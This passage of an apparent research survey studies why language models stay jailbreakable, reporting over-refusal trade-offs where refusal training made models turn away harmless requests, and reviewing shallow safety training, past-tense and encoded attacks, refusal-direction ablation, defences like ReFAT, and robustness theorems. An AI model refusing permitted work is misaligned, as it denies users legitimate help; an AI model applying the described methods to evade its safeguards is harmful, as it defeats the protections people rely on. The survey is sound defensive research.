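A 0.3% limit still allows 300,000 working attacks out of 10⁸ possible ones. To be equally confident that no more than 100 work, a tester would need about 3 million failed draws. The limit is also on the number of attacks, not the number of mechanisms, so the 300,000 could all be versions of one trick that a single patch would stop, or they could involve hundreds of different weaknesses.

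### Why red-teaming breaks the assumptions

Both calculations assume that the draws are independent, that future attacks come from the same distribution and that the model stays the same. Red-teamers share tricks and reuse what worked, so one popular mechanism may account for half the recorded attacks. Mechanisms seen only once then become rarer, which makes the Good–Turing estimate too low for an attacker who works differently.

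A bounty programme that pays only for new techniques has the opposite effect, because nobody reports duplicates. If every mechanism in the record appears once, the estimate is 100%, however few mechanisms remain to be found. Some successes never enter the record, because a red-teamer with one working technique has little reason to look for another, and criminals don't publish theirs.

Random draws also understate what a skilled attacker can do, as FAR.AI's expert showed on the weaker models. The expert's own failures would give a better upper limit on the success rate, but 500 failures only lower it to 0.6%, and only for variants this expert would build from the same 67 primitives. Neither limit covers attacks that use a primitive outside the set. Once a developer patches the model, the earlier results apply to a version that has been replaced.

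### Can the flaws in a program run out?

Security researchers had a similar argument about ordinary software twenty years ago. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a workshop paper from 2004, started from a simple model. If a program has *N* flaws and each is equally likely to be the next one found, discoveries should slow down in proportion to the number left:

rate = *N* × *b* × e^(−*bt*),

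where *t* is time and *b* sets how fast the supply shrinks. A rate that stays flat suggests a supply so large that finding flaws hardly reduces it.

Rescorla looked for this decline in a US government database of reported flaws. He fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the data for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 flaws each, and found no significant decline for any of them. When he pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs, with assumptions that favoured a decline, the supply halved no faster than about every two and a half years. He couldn't rule out that there was no decline at all. In that case, he argued, publishing flaws might do more harm than good, since attackers learn of them before many users have installed the fix.

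Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, answered in 2006 with more careful data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They traced 140 flaws, reported over seven and a half years, back to the version that introduced each one. They found that 87 of the flaws had been there since the start of the period. Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Using a model, they estimated that 67.6% of the original flaws had been found, which would leave about 42.

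The supply shrank slowly, though. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original flaws, and the decline started later and was slower than Ozment had first estimated in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and 263 flaws and agreed that the system had become more secure. They reached the same conclusion about the Firefox browser, but found that newer code wasn't necessarily safer than older code.

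Neither side in the original dispute could measure how hard people were looking. Fewer reports may mean that there are fewer flaws, that people are less interested in looking, or that searchers have reached the limit of their methods. Events in 2026 suggest that the limits of search methods matter a lot. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. That flaw must have been in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 helped find 22 flaws in Firefox and that an early version of Mythos Preview then found 271.

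So the earlier decline partly reflected which flaws people could find with the tools they had. The jailbreak dictionary has the same limitation. Its score levelled off for attacks published up to 2024, and better attackers might find skills that don't appear in those papers.

Mozilla nevertheless expects defenders to find all the flaws eventually. It argues that the number is finite because people built Firefox in modules whose correctness they can reason about. An expert could have found any of the flaws that AI has found in Firefox so far.

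### How a model differs from a program

That argument doesn't carry over to a language model, because training sets its weights and doesn't arrange them in parts that a person can check. The supply of weaknesses isn't fixed either. At least 61% of the code in the last OpenBSD version that Ozment and Schechter studied was unchanged from the first, so repairs to it could accumulate, but AI companies often replace their models within months. Retraining can bring back a weakness that an earlier version had lost, and new abilities can create new ones. For example, a model that learns to read a cipher can then be attacked with requests written in it.

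It is also hard to say when a weakness in a model has been fixed. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and correct them, but a fix to a model may only make a jailbreak work less often, for example once in ten thousand attempts instead of once in a hundred. Whether that jailbreak still belongs on the list depends on how many attempts an attacker can make.

In one respect, however, models are easier to defend than ordinary software. Fixing one faulty line in a program usually doesn't fix others, whereas the filter in Peng and colleagues' study learned from one example to block many attacks it hadn't been trained on. The nearest equivalent in software is rewriting a program in a safer language, which prevents whole classes of flaw. Mozilla has done this for parts of Firefox, but says it can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of older code.

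## Does the trouble lie in shallow safety training?

If a patch often stops a jailbreak without removing the weakness behind it, models may be learning to refuse in the wrong way. Researchers have called safety training shallow because it may cover too few forms of request, change little beyond the first words of an answer, depend on how a request is worded, or rely on a single signal inside the model. Most of the evidence comes from 2023 and 2024. Companies have since replaced the models involved, so the success rates are out of date, though the explanations may still apply.

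### Abilities that outrun safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes of jailbreaks in *Jailbroken*. One is *competing objectives*. A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can set these goals against each other. For example, harmless-looking instructions about the answer's format can leave no natural place for a refusal. The other cause is *mismatched generalisation*. A model gets its abilities from a vast and varied body of text, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It can therefore understand requests in forms, such as codes, that its safety training never included.

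The researchers tried about 30 attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests adapted from the two companies' own red-teaming. To test the first cause, they neutralised or reversed the key wording in two attacks. Success on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% for one attack and from 25% to zero for the other, though the sample is small and 22% is only seven requests. To test the second cause, they put the requests in a common text encoding, which succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it couldn't decode them.

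On GPT-4, these three attacks together succeeded on 56% of requests. That is no better than trying them separately would be if their successes were independent:

1 − 0.78 × 0.75 × 0.66 ≈ 61%.

On Claude v1.3, the combination succeeded 66% of the time, compared with the 48% predicted by the same calculation. Adding more techniques raised the rate on GPT-4 to 94%. For both models, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each of the 32 requests. On 317 new requests, at least one of the three best attacks succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

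Claude v1.3 also showed that training against one kind of attack may do little to stop others. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play. The role-play attack that did best on GPT-4, with a 75% success rate, never worked on Claude, which refused even a harmless request in the same form. Other attacks still succeeded on every request.

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone wouldn't solve either problem. Safety training usually penalises a model for moving too far from its original text-predicting behaviour, so training has to trade safety against that behaviour whatever the model's size. Larger models also gain abilities that safety training may not cover, such as GPT-4's ability to read the encoding. Recent models support this second point, since the strongest can read ciphers that weaker ones can't.

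But the argument doesn't rule out safety training that grows with a model's abilities, which is what the researchers recommended. They had no access to the companies' training data, so their evidence for both causes is indirect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends mismatched generalisation to attacks that combine several techniques. A model may resist each technique on its own and still fail when a combination takes the request too far from its training examples.

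### Only the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at where in an answer safety training has its effect. A model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. The researchers took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written, and compared two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, with the same models before safety training. At each position *k* in the answer, they calculated

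*D*ₖ = Σ *P*(*w*) × log(*P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*)),

where *P*(*w*) is the probability that the chat model writes token *w* next, *Q*(*w*) is the same probability for the original model, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If the two models agree, *D*ₖ is zero. If the only choices were to refuse or comply, and the chat model refused with probability 99% and the original with 10%, it would be about 2.2.

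The chat model differed greatly from the original model in the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the original would have.

Training can take this shortcut because

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful first token) × P(the rest, given that token).

Suppose the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9. The model then gives the harmful answer only 0.09% of the time, so it looks very safe in a test. But an attacker who gets past the first token succeeds 90% of the time.

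Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does little to teach safe behavior beyond the first few words of an answer. People who write example answers don't start giving harmful instructions and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings it would need to learn to recover from.

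The shortcut works surprisingly well in ordinary use. The original Llama model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. Gemma's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The chat versions of both models opened about 96% of their answers to these requests with one or two stock phrases.

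The researchers then trained the Llama chat model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, along with ordinary conversations. The attack success rates (ASR) changed as follows:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the answer with 5 to 40 harmful tokens | 42% to 57% | 3% to 5% |
| Adding text found by a gradient-based search (two sets of requests) | 37% and 66% | 18% and 19% |
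| Varying how randomly the model picks words (two sets) | 55% and 84% | 11% and 1% |

The model stayed nearly as useful, winning 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model instead of 51.8%.

This is good evidence that shallowness in this sense causes some jailbreaks, because the attacks became less effective when the researchers changed the depth. Shallowness explains forced openings better than it explains the other attacks. The gradient-based search still worked on nearly a fifth of requests, and the test was probably too easy. That search looks for text that makes the model begin by agreeing, which is a sensible goal against a model whose safety depends on its first words. An attacker facing the new model would also look for text that prevents it from refusing later in the answer. Qi and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks may defeat their method.

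Later work has extended the effect of safety training deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Its method raised the average suppression between positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models, which also became more resistant to forced openings. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, even though the model keeps writing. The signal was clearest when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn. So these models had the information needed to stop, but their training hadn't connected it to what they wrote next.

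### A change of tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested a much simpler weakness. They rewrote 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with 20 versions of each, and counted an attack as successful if any version produced a harmful answer. The attack success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% on GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B.

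Part of the increase comes from having 20 attempts, but a single attempt already worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. The success rate was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge and 65% with a Llama model. Some questions about the past are legitimate history, so part of the disagreement between the judges may concern what a model ought to answer.

The pattern of failures suggests that the models relied heavily on wording. On most models, the attack almost always worked for requests about hacking or fraud. It worked less well for harassment and sexual content, where requests usually contain more obvious words. Questions about the future were also less effective, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

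The newer GPT-4o was much more resistant than GPT-3.5 Turbo to an older, more complicated attack, but more vulnerable to the simple new one. Text that a gradient-based search had found using another model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Rephrasing requests in the past tense succeeded on 47% and 65%, respectively, according to the same Llama judge.

To see whether more examples would help, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, mixed with ordinary conversations. They tested it on the other 50 requests and counted how many of 100 harmless requests about similar topics it refused.

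| Refusals as a share of the added training | ASR in the past tense, 20 attempts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model learned to refuse these questions, and this carried over to new requests. But when the training stopped the attack completely, the model also refused more than a fifth of the borderline harmless requests. The researchers think more data would improve this trade-off. They didn't report whether the training helped against any other kind of rewording, so it may work only against this one.

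Refusal training carries over much better between languages than between tenses. The researchers suspect that a model represents the same request similarly in different languages, but has to represent past and present differently. If so, how similar two requests seem to a person is a poor guide to whether safety training on one will extend to the other.

### One signal for refusal

If refusal depended on a single signal inside the model, anything that weakened that signal would be a jailbreak. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. As a model reads a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. The researchers calculated

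*r* = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless ones.

Researchers identified a direction in the space of a model's activations that affects whether it refuses requests. When they removed that direction from everything the model computed, it mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

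After the change, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests when it ran without its developer's standard safety instructions, and 22.6% when it ran with them.

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, connected this direction to ordinary jailbreaks. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, successful attacks of all four kinds they tested moved the activations away from refusal along roughly this direction. When the researchers restored the activations along it to their usual level, the attacks almost entirely stopped working. Very different jailbreaks therefore seem to have shared a mechanism in these models, which is encouraging for defenders.

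Later studies found a more complicated picture. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several directions that control refusal independently, as well as *cones* in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models decline, including harmful requests, unclear ones and ones beyond the model's abilities. The refusal directions for different sets typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Adding any of them still made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Removing the safety direction mostly ended refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the other kinds of request.

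Refusal in the newest open models seems to depend less on a single direction. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing one direction was enough to suppress refusal in small Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the best single direction that left the model coherent reversed only 4% of refusals, according to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026). Arditi and colleagues had found a single refusal direction in a model with 72 billion parameters, so size can't be the whole explanation, and changes in training are a likelier cause.

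*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers evidence for one such cause. In a small OLMo 2 model, refusal was concentrated in a few directions because the model had been trained on refusals that nearly all began the same way. Training on more varied openings spread the refusal signal out and made it harder to remove. The single direction and the stock phrases that Qi and colleagues noticed may therefore both result from the same repetitive training data.

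A refusal signal can be spread out and still be easy to bypass. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no single refusal direction in the models it studied, yet refusal was still fragile at the start of the answer. Recognising harm and refusing may also be partly separate. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A jailbreak could suppress refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

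### Training without the signal

Yu and colleagues used their finding to design a defence called *ReFAT*. During training, they remove the refusal direction from some of the harmful requests and teach the model to refuse anyway. The training minimises

−*p* × E[log P(refusal, direction removed)] − (1 − *p*) × E[log P(refusal)] − E[log P(helpful answer)],

where *p* is the chance of removing the direction. The first two averages are over harmful requests and the last is over harmless ones. The model has to learn other grounds for refusing, because the easiest one is sometimes missing.

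They compared this with other methods on 400 harmful requests. R2D2 trains a model on attack text that a search keeps updating. *Latent adversarial training* disturbs the model's activations in whatever way most encourages a harmful answer, then trains it to refuse despite the disturbance. The ASRs for Llama 3 8B were:

| Added training | Text from a gradient-based search | Rewriting by a second model | Refusal direction removed |
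|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 30% | 53% |
| More refusal examples | 28% | 29% | 51% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 19% | 44% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 21% | 45% |
| ReFAT | 13% | 12% | 10% |

Adding more refusal examples made almost no difference on this model, but it did help Mistral 7B, which started with much weaker safety training. The success rate of human-written jailbreaks against Mistral 7B fell from 73% to 15%. Ordinary refusal training therefore seems to have diminishing returns, and further progress against these attacks required a different kind of training.

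ReFAT caused little over-refusal, and the Llama model still answered about 98% of harmless requests that sounded risky. The method also needed about 1,700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2 and ten times fewer than latent adversarial training.

Some attacks still succeeded when they pushed the model into another language or slang, unlike the plain English requests the researchers had used to find the direction. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, in a defence designed to fix a different kind of shallowness. Yu and colleagues also removed only one direction in their tests. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent ones, so an attacker with access to the weights might do better by targeting more of them.

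### Does deeper training close the gap?

There is good evidence that safety training was shallow in the models of 2023 and 2024. But deeper training wouldn't necessarily make a model robust. If it stopped some jailbreaks, that would show only that shallow training was one weakness, and the model may have others.

Cures for shallow safety training have worked much better against some jailbreaks than others. If shallowness caused all jailbreaks, a good cure should work about equally well against all of them. Qi and colleagues' training prevented 92% of the successful attacks that used the longest forced opening, but only 50% to 71% of those that used gradient-based search. Latent adversarial training cut the success rate of attack text found by search to a third, but barely helped when the refusal direction was missing.

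R2D2 is the clearest case of a defense that didn't generalize. It was trained on a sophisticated attack, which makes it harder to attack with text found by automated search. But in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's test, an R2D2 model complied with 98% of requests phrased in the past tense, the highest rate of any model they tried. The model was already weak, complying with 23% of the direct requests, but its training had plainly not prepared it for a simple change of tense.

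Circuit breaking goes deeper in another way, by acting on the model's internal processing that leads to a harmful answer, whatever form the request takes. It helped in the Best-of-N study, but an attacker who kept trying still succeeded on about half the requests.

OpenAI's first reasoning models did poorly on requests in the past tense, although teaching a model to reason about a written policy should help most with unfamiliar wording, because the model can work out what a request is for before it answers. The ASR was 84% for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview, or 50% for both according to the Llama judge. Summaries of the models' reasoning often described a request as possibly harmful and then as acceptable because it was about history, so the mistake was in how the models applied the policy. Their answers tended to be less specific than those of earlier models, so some of these successes would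 have been of little use to an attacker.

Those models date from 2024, and safety training has changed since. FAR.AI did not find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, which suggests that simple rewording is much less likely to produce one on the best current systems. But FAR.AI tested whole products, including their filters, so the result can't show how much of the improvement came from deeper training. Researchers have tested methods such as ReFAT separately, but mostly on small open models, and those methods still need to be tested against new attacks designed for them.

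Training on a wider range of attacks has given more hopeful results, as Dabas and colleagues found with their dictionary of attack skills. Deeper training may therefore close much of the gap, though perhaps not all of it. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) argues that, under certain assumptions, removing every route from refusal to compliance risks making a model less useful.

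### Two weaknesses with different remedies

Jacob Pfau's *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks* separates attacks by what they exploit, which helps to explain why the fixes work so unevenly.

*Cognition attacks* exploit the way a model processes its input. A capable model contains many mechanisms that are useful for ordinary text, and an unusual input, such as a string of odd text found by gradient-based search, can make them interact in ways nobody intended. *Generalisation attacks* exploit cases where training left the right behaviour unspecified. For example, training on ordinary questions and answers may not settle what a model should do when a user asks for dangerous instructions and claims that someone will kill them if the model refuses.

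Pfau expects generalisation attacks to become steadily less effective as developers train on more data and explore more situations. The effect on cognition attacks is less clear. Rewording or filtering the input should help against many cognition attacks, probably because they often depend on an exact string of text. It shouldn't help much against generalisation attacks, because a misleading story usually remains misleading when reworded.

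The experiments fit this fairly well. A few hundred examples were enough to stop the past-tense attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, although they also caused over-refusal. Adding refusal examples didn't help Llama 3 8B resist attack text found by search, but disturbing its activations during training cut the attack's success rate by half or more. R2D2 was trained on attack text found by search, and the past-tense attack still worked on it. A developer who used only one of these remedies would keep finding jailbreaks of the other kind, and might wrongly conclude that nothing works.

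Some attacks, such as encoded requests, are hard to classify. Pfau counts these as cognition attacks, while Wei and colleagues attribute their success to safety training that didn't generalise. If poor generalisation is the cause, training on a few codes should protect a model against others. Peng and colleagues' rapid-response filter gives some support for this, since it learned to block many unseen variants of an attack, but a filter may learn differently from the model it protects.

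More training data also can't settle how a model should respond when the developer hasn't decided. Reasonable people could disagree about what a model should tell the threatened user in Pfau's example, or how much detail it should give when asked about historical crimes. If the training examples treat such cases inconsistently, a model trained on more of them will still be inconsistent, and an attacker can look for the versions of a request that it answers.

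## Is there a proof that full robustness is impossible?

Researchers have proved many theorems about the limits of robustness, but none shows that every possible language model has a jailbreak. Each theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, attacks must exist or resisting them requires giving something up. Some of the assumptions are realistic and others are very artificial. The oldest results are about image classifiers and come from the geometry of spaces with many dimensions.

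### Why a few mistakes can be close to everything

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduces a task simple enough to analyse exactly. A classifier has to tell which of two spheres a point is on, where the spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But an adversarial search found mistakes on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

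On a sphere of radius 1 in *n* dimensions, the squares of a point's *n* coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√*n*, or 0.045 when *n* = 500. Whichever direction we call north, nearly every point therefore lies in a narrow band around the equator.

Now suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, and all its mistakes lie in a cap around the north pole. Each coordinate roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.045, and 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the middle. The cap therefore begins at a height of only

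2.33 × 0.045 ≈ 0.104,

so a typical point near the equator is only about 0.1 away from a mistake.

A cap is the best case for the defender. An *isoperimetric inequality*, a theorem about how compact a shape can be, shows that of all sets with the same area, a cap has the greatest average distance from the rest of the sphere. For any classifier with error rate *μ*, the average distance to the nearest mistake is therefore at most about

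Φ⁻¹(1 − *μ*) / √*n*,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

| Error rate | Greatest average distance in 500 dimensions | In 50,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.104 | 0.0104 |
| 0.1% | 0.138 | 0.0138 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 | 0.0213 |

Doubling the distance from 0.104 would require cutting mistakes by a factor of about 6,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three designs, and all came close to this limit.

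The theorem still allows a perfect classifier, which would have no adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues got one by training a simpler network, well suited to the task, on unlimited data. When they trained the same network on only a million points, it again made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but it still had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that should give a nearly perfect classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

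Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to data that isn't evenly spread. They considered pictures with *n* pixel values between 0 and 1. Let *U* be the highest density that a class of pictures reaches, where *U* = 1 means the class is spread evenly over all possible pictures. If the classifier gives this class's label to no more than half of all possible pictures, then a random picture from the class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within distance *ε*, with probability at least

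1 − *U* × e^(−2π*ε*²) / (2π*ε*).

For *U* = 1 and *ε* = 1, this is 99.97%. A distance of 1 is small for CIFAR-10 pictures. Each has 3,072 values, so an all-black picture and an all-white one are √3,072 ≈ 55 apart.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes instead that a smooth function generates each picture from *d* random numbers. If moving those numbers by a distance of 1 changes the picture by at most *L*, then a change of 2*L* is enough to alter the label of more than 80% of pictures, as long as no class covers more than half of them. On the paper's scale, a typical picture's size is about √*d*, so with *L* = 1 the change is 20% of the picture's size when *d* is 100 and 2% when *d* is 10,000.

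*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) points out that most impossibility theorems start from a classifier's ordinary mistakes and show that adversarial examples follow from them. But some bounds hold even for a classifier that makes no mistakes. Fawzi and colleagues' bound is general enough that it would apply to people too. They conclude that if human vision does resist small changes, a smooth function of many random numbers can't describe natural images.

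### Do real images have this shape?

The weak point of these theorems is their assumption about how spread out the data is. Suppose the pictures in a class fill only half the brightness range for each of their 3,072 values. Then *U* is 2^3,072, or about 10^925, and Shafahi and colleagues' formula guarantees nothing until *ε* reaches about 18, a third of the distance from an all-black picture to an all-white one. The usual attack on CIFAR-10, which shifts each value by up to 8 out of 255, moves a picture by at most 1.7.

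Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the spread of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. Turning each pixel of a handwritten digit into a block of identical pixels adds many dimensions, but it doesn't make the best possible classifier easier to fool, relative to the picture's size. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured.

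*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) works out what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. Such a classifier has to keep most pictures at least *ε* away from the edge of their class's region. But in many dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is near its edge. In 3,072 dimensions, for example, a ball of radius 0.99 has only about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of the volume of a ball of radius 1. So the pictures must be concentrated in a tiny part of the space.

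Crowding alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could crowd into the same place. But if the classes occupy separate regions more than 2*ε* apart, a classifier that labels everything within *ε* of a region with that region's class is robust. Pal and colleagues' general theorem doesn't show how to find those regions from examples.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues tested the geometric explanation on real images. They looked for a set of misclassified images that would grow as little as possible when an attacker could alter every pixel slightly. On CIFAR-10, they found a set covering about 14% of images that grew to 29%. Mądry and colleagues' network had a similar ordinary error rate but got 53% wrong under attack, so geometry alone couldn't explain its weakness. On MNIST, the set grew to 8.3% and the network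 got 10.7% wrong under attack, so that network may already have been near its limit.

The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench now misclassifies about 26% of images under attack, below the 29% estimate. This doesn't contradict the estimate, because it used the older network's rate of ordinary mistakes and came from a search that might have missed better sets.

Newer geometric proofs are simpler but don't remove this doubt. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers a common type of image network, but only with random weights, before training.

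None of this applies directly to jailbreaks, because an attacker can rewrite a request completely instead of making only small changes to it. One way around the proof that Shafahi and colleagues list is to let the classifier answer "don't know", which might work because the proof assumes that every picture gets a label. But an attacker could then push ordinary pictures into the "don't know" region. Chatbots have a similar problem, since one that refuses whenever it is unsure will turn away harmless users.

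### What robustness costs the developer

Other theorems allow robust models but show that they can need more data, give up accuracy, or be larger or harder to train.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) proves the first of these for two classes with bell-curve noise. Suppose an input has 10,000 measurements, each averaging 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. The learner doesn't know which class is which, but it can use a single labelled example as its weights, multiplying each measurement of a new input by the matching measurement in the example and adding up the results. The difference between the classes contributes about 10,000 to the total and noise only about 2,600, so the learner is nearly always right.

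An attacker who shifts every measurement by 0.5 in the worst direction lowers the total by about 20,000, because the noise in the example has made the weights far too large. If the learner averages 100 examples, most of the noise in the weights cancels out, so the same attack lowers the total by only about 5,000 and the answer stays correct. According to the summary in *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), one example is enough for ordinary accuracy in the paper's general setting, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows with the square root of the number of measurements. Robustness therefore requires more data, which a developer can collect.

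Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that robustness can also conflict with accuracy. In their example, one strong feature gives the right answer 95% of the time, and many weak features together give it almost always. A small change can make all the weak features point to the wrong class. Any classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs must rely on the weak features, and its robust accuracy can be at most 19%:

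(0.95 / 0.05) × 1% = 19%.

Accuracy and robustness conflict here because the attack destroys evidence that the classifier needs for its last few points of accuracy. If people can still classify the altered inputs reliably, enough evidence remains for a better classifier to be, in principle, both accurate and robust.

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) shows that a network may need many more parameters to be robust than to fit its training data. A network can memorise *n* noisy examples with about *n* parameters, but it needs about *n* × *d*, where *d* is the number of input dimensions, to ensure that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. For the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, that is roughly 50,000 × 3,072 ≈ 154 million parameters, which is well within reach today. The theorem assumes noisy labels, a network that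 fits even the noise, and inputs spread out as in the geometric proofs. It gives a minimum size for robustness but doesn't guarantee that a network of that size is robust.

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task where a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples contains enough information to find it. They proved that a broad family of learning algorithms, those that learn from averages over the data, would need an impractical amount of computation to find it, though learning an ordinary, fragile classifier for the same task is easy. They designed the task to be hard, so it is unclear how often real tasks are like this.

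### Can a long enough prompt bring out any behaviour?

The best-known theorem about language models comes from Wolf, Wies and colleagues' *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They treat a model as a mixture of two writers, one harmful and one well behaved. Before any prompt, the harmful writer has a small weight *α*. As the model reads a prompt, the weights shift towards whichever writer was more likely to have written it, according to Bayes' rule:

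odds of the harmful writer = *α* / (1 − *α*) × P(prompt from harmful writer) / P(prompt from well-behaved writer).

Suppose each sentence of the prompt is on average e^*β* times as likely to come from the harmful writer. After *k* sentences, the odds have grown by about e^(*βk*), so the harmful writer becomes the more likely one after about

*k* = (1/*β*) × log(1/*α*)

sentences. If *α* is one in a million and *β* is 1, that takes 14 sentences, and 19 are enough for 99%. If better safety training makes *α* a million times smaller, the attacker needs only 14 sentences more. As long as *α* is above zero, some prompt will be long enough.

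All of this depends on *β* staying above some minimum however long the prompt gets, which means the two writers must remain distinguishable. If *β* is 0.01, the 14 sentences become about 1,400, and if it falls quickly towards zero, no length may be enough. It could fall if the well-behaved writer were also likely to produce such text, for example when quoting a criminal in a novel. Wolf and colleagues suggest that safety training may make such attacks easier, because a sharper separation between good and bad behaviour raises *β*.

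Many-shot jailbreaking seems to roughly fit this theorem, since each added example of compliance makes a harmful answer more likely. The fit isn't exact because Anil and colleagues measured a power law, while a mixture of two fixed writers would shift exponentially. Ackerman and Panickssery's training, which often flattened the curve completely in a small model, may be an example of a defence that lowers *β*. The theorem also leaves out filters, which should fairly easily spot a prompt full of text that only a harmful writer would produce.

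### Probabilities that never reach zero

Two theorems from 2026 concern the difference between making harmful answers rare and removing them. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) is about safety training that lowers the probability of harmful answers but never sets it to zero. If the original model could give a harmful answer, the trained model still can, because a positive probability multiplied by a positive factor is still positive. But if that factor were 10⁻³⁰, nobody would ever see the answer.

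Dutt and colleagues then claim that filters can't remove the remaining harm if they can query the model only a limited number of times. This can't be right as stated, because a filter that replaces every answer with a refusal needs no queries and lets no harm through. The claim needs a further condition, such as a minimum level of usefulness. One of their supporting theorems avoids this problem because it concerns how closely a filter can imitate an ideal one that removes only harmful answers, and a filter that always refuses is a poor imitation.

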